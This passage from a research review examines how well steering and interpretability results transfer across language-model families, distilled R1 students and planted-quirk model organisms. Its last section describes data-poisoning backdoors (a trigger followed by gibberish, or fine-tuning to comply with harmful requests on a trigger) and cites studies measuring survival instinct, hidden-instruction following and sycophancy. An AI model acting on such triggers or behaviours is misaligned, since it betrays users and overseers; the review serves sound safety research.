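The first method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares the predictions of a late layer with those of an earlier one, and adds no vector to the residual stream. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge enters gradually through the layers, so a correct answer should gain more probability on the way to the last layer than one that only sounds plausible. The method has four steps for each new token.

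1. The program applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers, which gives a probability for every token at each layer.
2. It picks the candidate layer $E$ whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer, $L$.
3. It discards tokens whose probability is too far below the highest one and scores every remaining token $w$ by its growth between the two layers:

$$s(w)=\log\frac{q_L(w)}{q_E(w)}$$

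4. It converts these scores back into probabilities.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. The last layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.40 and Canberra 0.30, while the earlier layer gives them 0.20 and 0.03. Sydney's probability doubles between the two layers and Canberra's grows tenfold, so DoLa selects Canberra, with a probability of 0.83 if these are the only two tokens left. But if the earlier probabilities were 0.004 and 0.003, both would grow a hundredfold. DoLa would then give each city a probability of 0.50, and comparing the layers would not help identify the right answer.

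Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from seven families. TruthfulQA consists of questions that are easy to answer with a common misconception, and in FACTOR the model has to pick the true continuation of a news text. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA with DoLa | FACTOR | FACTOR with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
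| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

The original study of DoLa used only Llama 1, the one family where it clearly helps on both tests. Pythia gains three points on TruthfulQA and loses three on FACTOR. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise, and the largest is a loss of five points in Qwen 2 72B. The comparison is biased in DoLa's favour, because each of its TruthfulQA figures is the best of nine settings, chosen by that same score. The appendix gives different TruthfulQA baselines from the main text for three models. In Qwen 2 7B, the lower baseline of 35.5% turns the loss into a small gain,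 but the drop in Qwen 2 72B appears in both the main text and the appendix.

A scoring error had made the method look better than it was. The original study added up the scores from step 3 over all the tokens of an answer and skipped step 4. Da Silva and colleagues found that these scores were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals. They recalculated a second TruthfulQA measure, the share of probability that goes to correct answers, with and without the error. DoLa improved all seven of the smaller models by 14 to 23 points with the error, but only Llama 1 and Pythia gained more than two points without it. Adding 20 to every logit, without using DoLa, improved the same seven models by 12 to 21 points with the error. A result can therefore recur across model families because the experiments share a mistake.

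The logit lens suggests why DoLa fails. In most of the models, the correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions both have very low probabilities until a certain layer, where both rise sharply. This resembles the second version of the Australian example. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that a second stage of pretraining, now common among developers, causes the late rise. They checked saved versions of OLMo from different points in its training and found the pattern already there after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage. They could run this check on only one model, so they do not rule out the explanation for others.

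### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods are closer to CAA, since both change the residual stream at one layer. They start from in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model will usually write "small". Both methods try to capture the task in a vector, so that the model can perform it without examples.

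To make a function vector, the experimenter averages the output of every attention head over prompts with ten correct examples. The experimenter then gives the model prompts with mismatched examples and inserts these averages, one head at a time, to see which heads best restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the best $n$ heads. A task vector is simpler. The experimenter records the residual stream at one layer while the model reads a prompt with five examples. The two methods then change a new prompt's residual stream $x$ in different ways:

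$$x'=x+\alpha v_{\text{function}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x'=v_{\text{task}}$$

The function vector adds to the stream, as CAA does, while the task vector replaces it.

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. For each model and task, they divided the accuracy with steering by the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many model-task pairs reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

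| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The full search covered every layer, up to eight values of $n$ and eight coefficients, or as many as 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. Each setting was scored on 50 word pairs and the best was reported, so the second row is optimistic for the same reason as the best layer in a sweep. Even so, in about a quarter of the combinations of model and task, no setting recovered half of the five-example accuracy. The percentages mix differences between models with differences between tasks, but the results for particular models show that the families differ.

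| Model or family | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Task vectors worked reasonably well on every task. For capitals, a function vector from 2 of the 448 heads was nearly as good as the best one. |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | For capitals, the function vector had no effect with fewer than 128 of the 1,024 heads and improved up to 512. |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The heads that mattered varied from task to task. |
| Qwen 2 7B | Task vectors failed on many tasks. |
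| OLMo and OLMo 2 | Function vectors worked fairly well. |
| Gemma 2 | Function vectors gave uneven results, with especially poor ones in the 27B model. |

The original function vectors paper studies GPT-J most closely, and the original DoLa paper uses the Llama 1 family. These models may favour the methods, because researchers adjust a new method until it works in the model they have and are more likely to publish it if it does. The first result will therefore tend to overstate how well the method works in other models.

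Size and post-training affected the two methods differently. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, while function vectors showed no such pattern. Post-trained models responded better to function vectors on average than their base versions did, but in most cases post-training made no difference to how well task vectors worked. A model that is easy to steer with one method may therefore be hard to steer with another.

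Da Silva and colleagues conclude that all three methods rest on flawed assumptions about how transformers work. DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually. Function vectors rely on a few heads carrying the task, which seems true of GPT-J but not of Mistral on the same task. Both kinds of vector rely on the model responding at one or more layers, and some models responded at none. Among the models that did respond, the best layer varied widely, as it did in Raj's comparison of Qwen2.5 with the Llama and Mistral models.

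They could not explain why some models fit the assumptions better. They compared the number of layers and heads, the width, the vocabulary and the type of attention, and found no pattern. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, a distilled model, where the logit lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers. Finding the cause would require training models that differ in only one respect, which they could not afford to do. They also did not test CAA or any safety behaviour, so their failure rates can't be applied directly to a refusal vector.

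### The role of direction in two models

Two models can respond to the same method with similar strength for different reasons. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model prompts with ten mismatched examples and added a function vector about a quarter of the way through the layers. The vector was for turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen and for translating English into Spanish in Llama.

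They then replaced the function vector with other vectors of the same length and measured the change in log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They divided this change by the gain from copying in the model's own states from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as copying those states.

| Added vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
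|---|---|---|
| The task's function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The other task's function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Average difference between correct and mismatched prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| The same difference for the individual prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the task's own function vector had much effect. In Qwen, the Spanish-translation vector helped with past tenses about as much as the past-tense vector did. The random vector helped much less, so direction still mattered somewhat in Qwen. A researcher who tested only each task's own function vector would have reported success in both models and missed this difference between them.

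The result does not show that Qwen models in general are less sensitive to direction, because Shih and colleagues chose a separate task, layer and coefficient for each model, and any of these could explain the difference. The push was also stronger in Qwen, where the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between a correct and a mismatched prompt, compared with 26 times in Llama. A more extreme push may disturb a model in less specific ways. Running both tasks in both models at matched strength would separate these explanations.

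### How the baseline changes the verdict

Whether steering counts as successful also depends on what it is compared with. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts per model and layer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that is full of the concept but unreadable gets no credit. The results below are for layer 20.

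| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained on examples | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Difference in means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Difference in means works like CAA but without matched pairs. It scores less than a third as high as prompting, but would appear to work well if compared only with sparse autoencoder features. The choice of baseline can also change the apparent effect of model size. ReFT-r1 scores higher in the larger model, but the gap between it and prompting grows from 0.22 to 0.45 because the larger model follows prompts much better.

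AxBench covers only one model family, and later results are mixed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on the AxBench score, but none made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects, such as lost accuracy or changes in safety behaviour. Prompting also tended to do better in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025).

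*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for two Llama models. Steering with autoencoder features raised the behaviour rating from 2.78 to 3.34 in the 8B model and from 3.09 to 3.57 in the 70B, while prompting raised it only to 2.98 and 3.11, though prompting did preserve accuracy and coherence. The prompts were simple, whereas AxBench used a language model to write a prompt for each concept, so the reversal could come from weaker prompts as easily as from the change of model family.

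### How many independent models there are

How much evidence 36 models provide depends on how closely models from the same family resemble one another. Suppose a researcher estimates the average effect from $n$ models, with $m$ models in each family. If $\tau$ is the spread of the true effect between models and $\rho$ is the correlation between two models of the same family, the variance of the average is

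$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{\tau^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The bracket is the cost of having relatives in the sample, since each model shares part of its deviation from the average with $m-1$ others. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the effective number, meaning the number of unrelated models that would estimate the average equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of models ranges from the full count, when $\rho$ is 0, to the number of families, when $\rho$ is 1 and a second model from the same family adds nothing. With 36 models in 14 families, the number of models per family, $m$, averages about 2.6.

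| Assumed correlation within a family | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 1 | 14 |

The formula also shows why it helps to test new families. At a within-family correlation of 0.5, twelve models from three families provide as much evidence as 4.8 independent models, which is less than six models from six families would provide.

The effective number of models falls further when families differ in size, because the largest family has the most weight in the average. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, uses three Llama 2 models, two Gemma models and one Qwen model. With a correlation of 0.5 between models in the same family, the effective number is 3.6 for this mix, compared with the 4 that the formula gives for six models in three equal families.

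The definition of a family matters even more. Da Silva and colleagues treat Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as separate families, although Meta developed both. Their appendix lists 37 models from only eight developers, including 13 Llama and nine Qwen models. If models from the same developer had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent models would fall to about eight. That estimate is probably too low for DoLa, which helped Llama 1 but not Llama 2 or Llama 3. But developers train on much of the same public text, so even models from different companies are not fully independent.

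All these figures depend on an assumed correlation, which may differ between behaviours. To estimate the correlation, a researcher needs several families with at least two models in each.

### What has recurred across families

Some findings have held up in more than one family. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easier to steer in a Llama 2 model were generally also easier to steer in a Qwen 1.5 model. Researchers have also reported that many chat models each have a single direction related to refusal. These findings are compatible with the failures above, because the same behaviours can be easy to steer in two models that need different layers, heads and coefficients.

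Shih and colleagues also found similarities between their two models. Copying in the state from a correct prompt at only one layer had almost no effect in either model. They built seven effective function vectors per model, added each one at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, between layers 18 and 25. So neither model seemed to turn the added vector quickly into a lasting representation of the task. However, agreement between two models is weak evidence about models in general.

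In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Coder 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text, then checked whether the model computed the next bit from the changed value. On two versions of the task, Qwen did so in 80% and 91% of cases, and Mistral did so in 93% and 94%.

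Before fine-tuning, the models stayed near the 50% expected by chance. So did versions fine-tuned on the same moves and final answers but without the intermediate states. The two families behaved alike here because Shih and colleagues had trained both to write out each step, so the result is evidence about models with that training but provides little evidence about Qwen and Mistral models as their developers released them.

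## Distilled and specially trained models as stand-ins

Distilled models raise the same difficulty as the models Shih and colleagues fine-tuned. A distilled model, or student, has the layers and starting weights of one model but learns part of its behaviour from another. Many steering experiments on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, use students of DeepSeek-R1, a very large model. What these experiments can show about R1 depends on what the students learned from it.

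### Two ways to distil a model

In one method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) calls these probabilities soft targets. For a text $x$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{w}p_T(w\mid x)\log\frac{p_T(w\mid x)}{p_S(w\mid x)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $w$. This is the same divergence that Luo and colleagues used to measure how much a vector disturbs a model.

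In the other method, the teacher writes answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them, as if people had written them. If $w^{*}$ is the token that the teacher wrote, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\log p_S(w^{*}\mid x)$$

Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to "sunny", "cold" and "wet" as the next word after "The weather today is", while the student assigns them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The soft loss is 0.22, and reducing it raises "cold" and lowers "wet". If the teacher writes "sunny", reducing the text loss on that sample raises only "sunny". Averaged over many samples, the text loss is also 0.22 above its minimum, so with enough unfiltered text both losses are lowest for the same student. But developers usually filter the text, so the student learns from a selection of the teacher's behaviour.

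Matching probabilities token by token is straightforward only if both models use the same vocabulary. Fine-tuning on written answers works for any pair of models, so DeepSeek could train both Qwen and Llama models on the same text.

Neither loss includes the residual stream. Two models can produce the same probabilities through different computations, so a student trained with either method may represent refusal differently from its teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) also trains parts of the student to match the teacher's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. Students trained this way did better than students trained on the teacher's outputs alone, which suggests that imitating outputs does not reliably copy the mechanism behind them.

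A student with fewer layers than its teacher cannot copy it layer by layer. DistilGPT-2 has six layers and its teacher, GPT-2, has twelve. *What Survives Distillation?* points out that some of the teacher's upper-layer components have no direct counterpart in the student, and examines how the student compensates. An experimenter who has steered GPT-2 at layer 9 can pick a layer at a similar fractional depth in DistilGPT-2, but has no guarantee that it performs the same function.

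### What the R1 students learned

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes four steps of further training.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. It used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and reasoning that stayed in one language.
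3. It collected about 800,000 samples of reasoning and other text and fine-tuned on them.
4. It used reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six student models on the samples from step 3, without giving them any reinforcement learning. Two students started from the mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, two from the general versions with 14 and 32 billion, and two from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

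About 49% of the samples are mathematics and 26% are code. Another 22% cover general subjects such as writing and factual questions, and the rest are science and logic. For most of the reasoning samples, DeepSeek had the model from step 2 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The students therefore learned from the teacher's reasoning with most of the failures removed.

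For some of the text, DeepSeek reused general samples from its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than using R1, and had V3 write the reasoning for some of those samples. It also set style rules, including short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers what the user needs. If an experimenter finds a direction for one of these habits in a student model, it may reflect DeepSeek's style rules.

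DeepSeek rewarded harmless answers only in step 4, after it had collected the samples. The students are therefore most closely related to the development version of R1 that had finished step 3. Step 4 raised that version's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but it raised the score on ArenaHard, which measures how well answers suit users, from 75.6 to 92.3. The students had no equivalent of step 4, so they may resemble R1 more closely in mathematics than in refusal.

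A steering result on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the smaller Llama student, is therefore a result about Llama 3.1 8B after training on this text. It does not test R1, even if both models write in the same way. DeepSeek reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent while it trained R1-Zero, a sister model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The students learned to write "wait" by imitation. This difference could matter, because when McKenzie and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. A self-correction vector in a student may therefore represent the wording of self-correction more than the checking of an answer.

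DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so other researchers can test R1 directly if they can afford to run and modify a 671-billion-parameter model.

### One R1 student beside three other reasoning models

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Qwen3 14B, QwQ 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on six behaviours. Three were tested with multiple-choice questions: preferring immediate reward, seeking wealth and showing a survival instinct. The other three were tested in free text: complying with harmful requests, following an instruction hidden in data, and siding with users whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

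They first sampled ten answers to every prompt. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced the behaviour in some answers but not others. The R1 student gave mixed answers to most prompts for all six behaviours. When the answers are mixed, the written reasoning can still change the outcome. If all ten agree, the model may have settled on its choice before it started to reason, and the reasoning may only justify it. But ten samples can't establish this for a single prompt, because a model with a 95% chance of giving one answer will give it ten times in a row 60% of the time.

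Kortukov and colleagues then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the student finish it repeatedly. For one harmful request, the student complied in 70% of the continuations when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began with "Alright, so I need to". An experimenter who samples one answer per prompt from this student could easily mistake this variation for an effect of steering.

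They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final behaviour from the middle of the reasoning. The probes picked the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on activations from the final answers were much worse at predicting the outcome from early reasoning. CAA has a similar limitation in a reasoning model. It records activations where the answer already shows the behaviour, so its vector may represent text that shows the behaviour rather than a tendency to produce it later. This is another reason not to assume that a recipe developed on ordinary chat models will suit reasoning models.

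One method uses the probes to select sentences instead of adding a steering vector. At each step, the model writes ten candidate sentences, and a program keeps the one whose activations the probe scores highest, or lowest, for the behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues compared this method with activation steering. Their steering vector was the average difference in activations between final answers with and without the behaviour, and they tried it at two or three layers per model.

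| Model | Layers tried | Depth | Complied with harmful requests, no steering | Behaviours for which activation steering failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15, 20, 25 of 32 | 48–81% | 70% | None reported |
| Qwen3 14B | 20, 32 of 40 | 51–82% | 48% | None reported |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20, 21 of 24 | 87–91% | 16% | Refusal, hidden instructions, wealth seeking |
| QwQ 32B | 32, 50 of 64 | 51–79% | 52% | Survival instinct |

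In gpt-oss-20b, steering for those three behaviours ruined almost every answer. Results from the R1 student would have predicted this poorly. In the student, activation steering was about as strong as sentence selection at settings that spoiled fewer than an additional 10% of answers. But it made the text less natural, raising perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) in 9 of 12 cases, while sentence selection raised it in one.

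The depths in the table may explain part of the difference. The experimenters steered the other three models both about halfway through and later, but steered gpt-oss-20b only at two neighbouring layers near the end, which isn't enough to show that it resists steering. The models also started with very different compliance rates, which makes the changes hard to compare.

The doses were high in all four models. Kortukov and colleagues scaled each vector to the length of the average activation and multiplied it by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 in either direction, so the smallest relative dose was roughly 0.5, compared with 0.20 in Raj's test of side effects. Some behaviours that seemed impossible to steer without ruining the text might have responded to a smaller dose. The token limits also differed, at 8,192 for the R1 student and 4,096 for the others. If steering made the reasoning longer, the other models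 would have reached their limit sooner and left more questions without a usable answer.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of distillation, because the four models differ in size, family and training. To measure the effect of fine-tuning on R1's text, an experimenter would have to apply the same steering procedure to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the fine-tuning. To find out whether the distilled model is representative of R1, the experimenter would also have to steer R1.

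### Models trained to have a known behaviour

Researchers also train small models, called model organisms, to show a particular behaviour, then use them to test methods for detecting hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they know what a method should find. A successful test is useful only if a planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one that arises in ordinary training.

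In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model matters. They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The first quirk was believing eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. The second was preferring Italian food, and the third was bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

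| Method | What the model trained on | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Answers that show the quirk | Alone, or with an equal amount of unrelated data |
| Synthetic documents | Articles, advertisements and other texts that take the quirk for granted | Alone, or with an equal amount of unrelated data |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the quirk | Alone, or with an equal amount of unrelated data |
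| Integrated preference training | The same kind of pairs, scattered through OLMo's original preference data | One |

The experimenters trained one model for each combination of three quirks, two base models and seven methods, which gives 42 models. They trained the seven OLMo cake models twice more with the data in a different order, and five submarine models once more on newly generated data, which brings the total to 61.

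Training on eighty examples drawn from synthetic documents was enough to give Gemma the preference for Italian food. Integrated training for the same quirk used 153,600 preference pairs, nearly all of them unrelated to food. Integrated training is more realistic, because a developer's model would normally pick up an unwanted habit from a small part of a large dataset.

A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at about the same rate. In OLMo, the cake models stated a false fact in roughly 23% to 31% of answers about cakes, and the submarine models mentioned submarines in about 75% to 81% of answers about the military. On unrelated prompts, the directly trained models showed their quirks in only 0.14% of answers on average. The main results exclude the submarine models trained on synthetic documents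 because another language model could often guess the OLMo versions' quirk from their ordinary answers alone.

The study then used these models as teachers. Each teacher answered questions, and a fresh copy of the other base model trained on the answers, so OLMo teachers had Gemma students and Gemma teachers had OLMo students. Using different base models avoids subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits through hidden signals in the training data. The study also included teachers that were given the quirk as an instruction in the prompt, without any training. Each teacher had two students, one of which trained partly on unrelated answers, for a total of 96 students. The results cover 87 of them, because eight had teachers that the main results leave out and one wrote incoherent text.

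### How easily four techniques found the quirks

The study used four techniques for reading a model's activations. The main one was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

1. The experimenters ran the model and an earlier version without the quirk on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, and subtracted one set of activations from the other.
2. They gave the differences to the oracle and asked it in general terms what information they contained.
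3. A second language model, which did not know the quirk, read the descriptions and guessed what the training had changed.
4. A judge compared the guess with the real quirk.

The steering test used a vector from the same kind of subtraction, averaged over 10,000 prompts and answers. Unlike a CAA vector, which comes from comparing two texts in one model, this vector comes from comparing two models on the same text. The experimenters added it to the model organism while it generated stories, jokes and other unrelated texts, then used a language model to try to identify the quirk from the output. The other two techniques, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translated the differences into tokens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers.

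The oracles identified the quirk far less often in students than in directly trained models.

| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preferences | 5.6% |

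Students had a lower average than the directly trained models for every combination of quirk and base model, with gaps of 5 to 55 percentage points. If each of the six gaps were equally likely to go either way, all six would favour the directly trained models one time in 64. The gaps are not fully independent, since they share three quirks and two base models, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Szablewski and colleagues tested the other three techniques on fewer students and got similar results.

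The study suggests that direct training on unnatural material leaves a trace in the activations besides the quirk itself. A student trains only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may learn the quirk without that trace. The experimenters did not test this explanation separately. Distillation also doesn't always hide a quirk, since students of the prompted teachers were among the easiest to read. However, some of them showed their quirks on unrelated prompts or gave them away in ordinary answers, which may account for their high scores.

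The training method that produced the most readable models also varied with the base model and the quirk. For the preference for Italian food, the methods ranked largely the same on OLMo and Gemma, both with the oracles and with steering, but for the cake facts the rankings differed substantially. Integrated training was the most consistent, nearly always scoring lowest or second-lowest with both techniques.

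Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Of eight comparisons with OLMo, the oracles did clearly worse on the mixed version in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four. The source of the data mattered more. When the experimenters regenerated the submarine data with a language model, the quirk appeared about as often as before but was generally harder to find with the logit lens and with steering.

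The order of the data made little difference in the reruns of the cake models. But the techniques mostly failed on them regardless of order, so the scores were close to zero and had little room to vary. A rerun with one of the more readable quirks would have been a stronger test.

The choice of layer also affected these results. Steering OLMo at layer 7 of 16 revealed its preference for Italian food much better than steering at layers 14 and 15, but the later layers were better for revealing the submarine quirk. A study that steered only at layer 7 would have ranked the two quirks differently from one that steered only at layer 14. Each model's reported score is the best from the two or three layers tried, so the absolute scores are slightly inflated.

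All the quirks in this study are harmless, and the models have only about one billion parameters, which is probably too few for behaviours such as planned deception. The techniques also worked best when the experimenters could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Outsiders can make that comparison for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because Meta has published Llama 3.1 8B, but not for most commercial models.

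The study covers only teachers and students with different architectures. R1 and its students also differ in architecture, so the result applies more naturally to them than to a family in which a large model teaches a small one of the same design. But R1's students learned to solve long problems, while the students in this experiment learned one small habit.

### Four risks of using one small distilled model

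A steering effect in a model distilled from R1 can differ from the effect in R1 for at least four reasons. Imagining a series of models between the two helps explain the difference.

| Symbol | Steering effect in |
|---|---|
| $S$ | The student that DeepSeek released |
| $\bar S$ | An average of many students trained in the same way |
| $L$ | A Llama model of the same size, trained with R1's full procedure |
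| $D$ | A DeepSeek base model of that size, trained with R1's full procedure |
| $R$ | R1 |

The total difference is then the sum of four parts:

$$S-R=\underbrace{(S-\bar S)}_{\text{one run}}+\underbrace{(\bar S-L)}_{\text{borrowed behaviour}}+\underbrace{(L-D)}_{\text{different base}}+\underbrace{(D-R)}_{\text{small size}}$$

The parts can cancel each other out. With hypothetical values of 0.05, −0.15, 0.10 and 0.02, the student would differ from R1 by only 0.02, even though three of the four parts would be larger in magnitude. Close agreement on one behaviour therefore does not show that the student and R1 would agree as closely on another.

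We have the least evidence about the risk of relying on a single training run. The reruns of the cake models are reassuring, but those models were not students. Szablewski and colleagues trained every student with the same random seed, and DeepSeek released only one student for each base model, so outsiders can't tell how much a second run would have differed.

The drop from 41.1% to 16.3% is the most direct evidence on borrowed behaviour, because it comes from comparing models with the same architecture and about the same rate of the quirk. It shows that a behaviour learned from a teacher's answers can look different inside the model from one learned directly. However, the study measured how easily the quirk can be found, not how strongly a CAA vector would change it. Its direct training was fine-tuning or preference training, so the result does not show how imitation compares with the reinforcement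 learning that R1 received.

The rankings changed between OLMo and Gemma, and results differed between model families in Da Silva and colleagues' tests, which shows that the base model matters. These results are a reason to expect a Llama model and a DeepSeek model to differ, but they aren't enough to predict in which direction.

The steering series described earlier stop at 72 billion parameters, and R1 has about nine times as many. Kortukov and colleagues studied models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but the developer or training recipe differed at nearly every size. The model organisms all had about one billion parameters.

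Comparing R1's students could supply some of the missing evidence. All six were trained on the same text. The 14B and 32B students also both started from Qwen2.5 models, so steering them at matched depth and dose would mostly test the effect of size. Comparing the Qwen 7B student with the Llama 8B student would mostly test the effect of the base model, although the Qwen base had already had extra training in mathematics. Neither comparison would show how R1 responds, but a large difference in either would be a reason not to use one student as a stand-in for R1.

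## Safety findings retested on larger models

The most direct way to learn whether a small-model result holds in larger models is to repeat the experiment on them. Researchers have done this for several safety findings that do not depend on steering. The number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a model hardly changed with model size. For two other effects, one study found that the effect grew with model size and a later one did not.

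### Poisoned documents: a similar number at every size

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents to create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text.

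In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training models from scratch with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained the trigger followed by several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

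An attack counted as successful if the perplexity of the model's text rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the text for the largest, the 13B model. If the attack had needed the same percentage at every size, the 13B model would have required about 5,400 documents.

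The models were trained with the same recipe, and the three seeds show how much results vary between runs. Few of the steering comparisons described earlier controlled training this well. But Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the minimum needed at each model size could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and the tests would miss a moderate trend within that range. They also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

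The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

A backdoor from pretraining matters most if it survives the training that follows. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but it tested backdoors planted after pretraining. Another team found that pretraining backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived further training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive safety training.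 They did find that a different backdoor, which made Pythia 6.9B switch to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. If pretraining backdoors are also more likely to persist in larger models, removing one from a small model would be poor evidence that the same treatment works on a large one.

### Emergent misalignment: present in small models, with an uncertain trend

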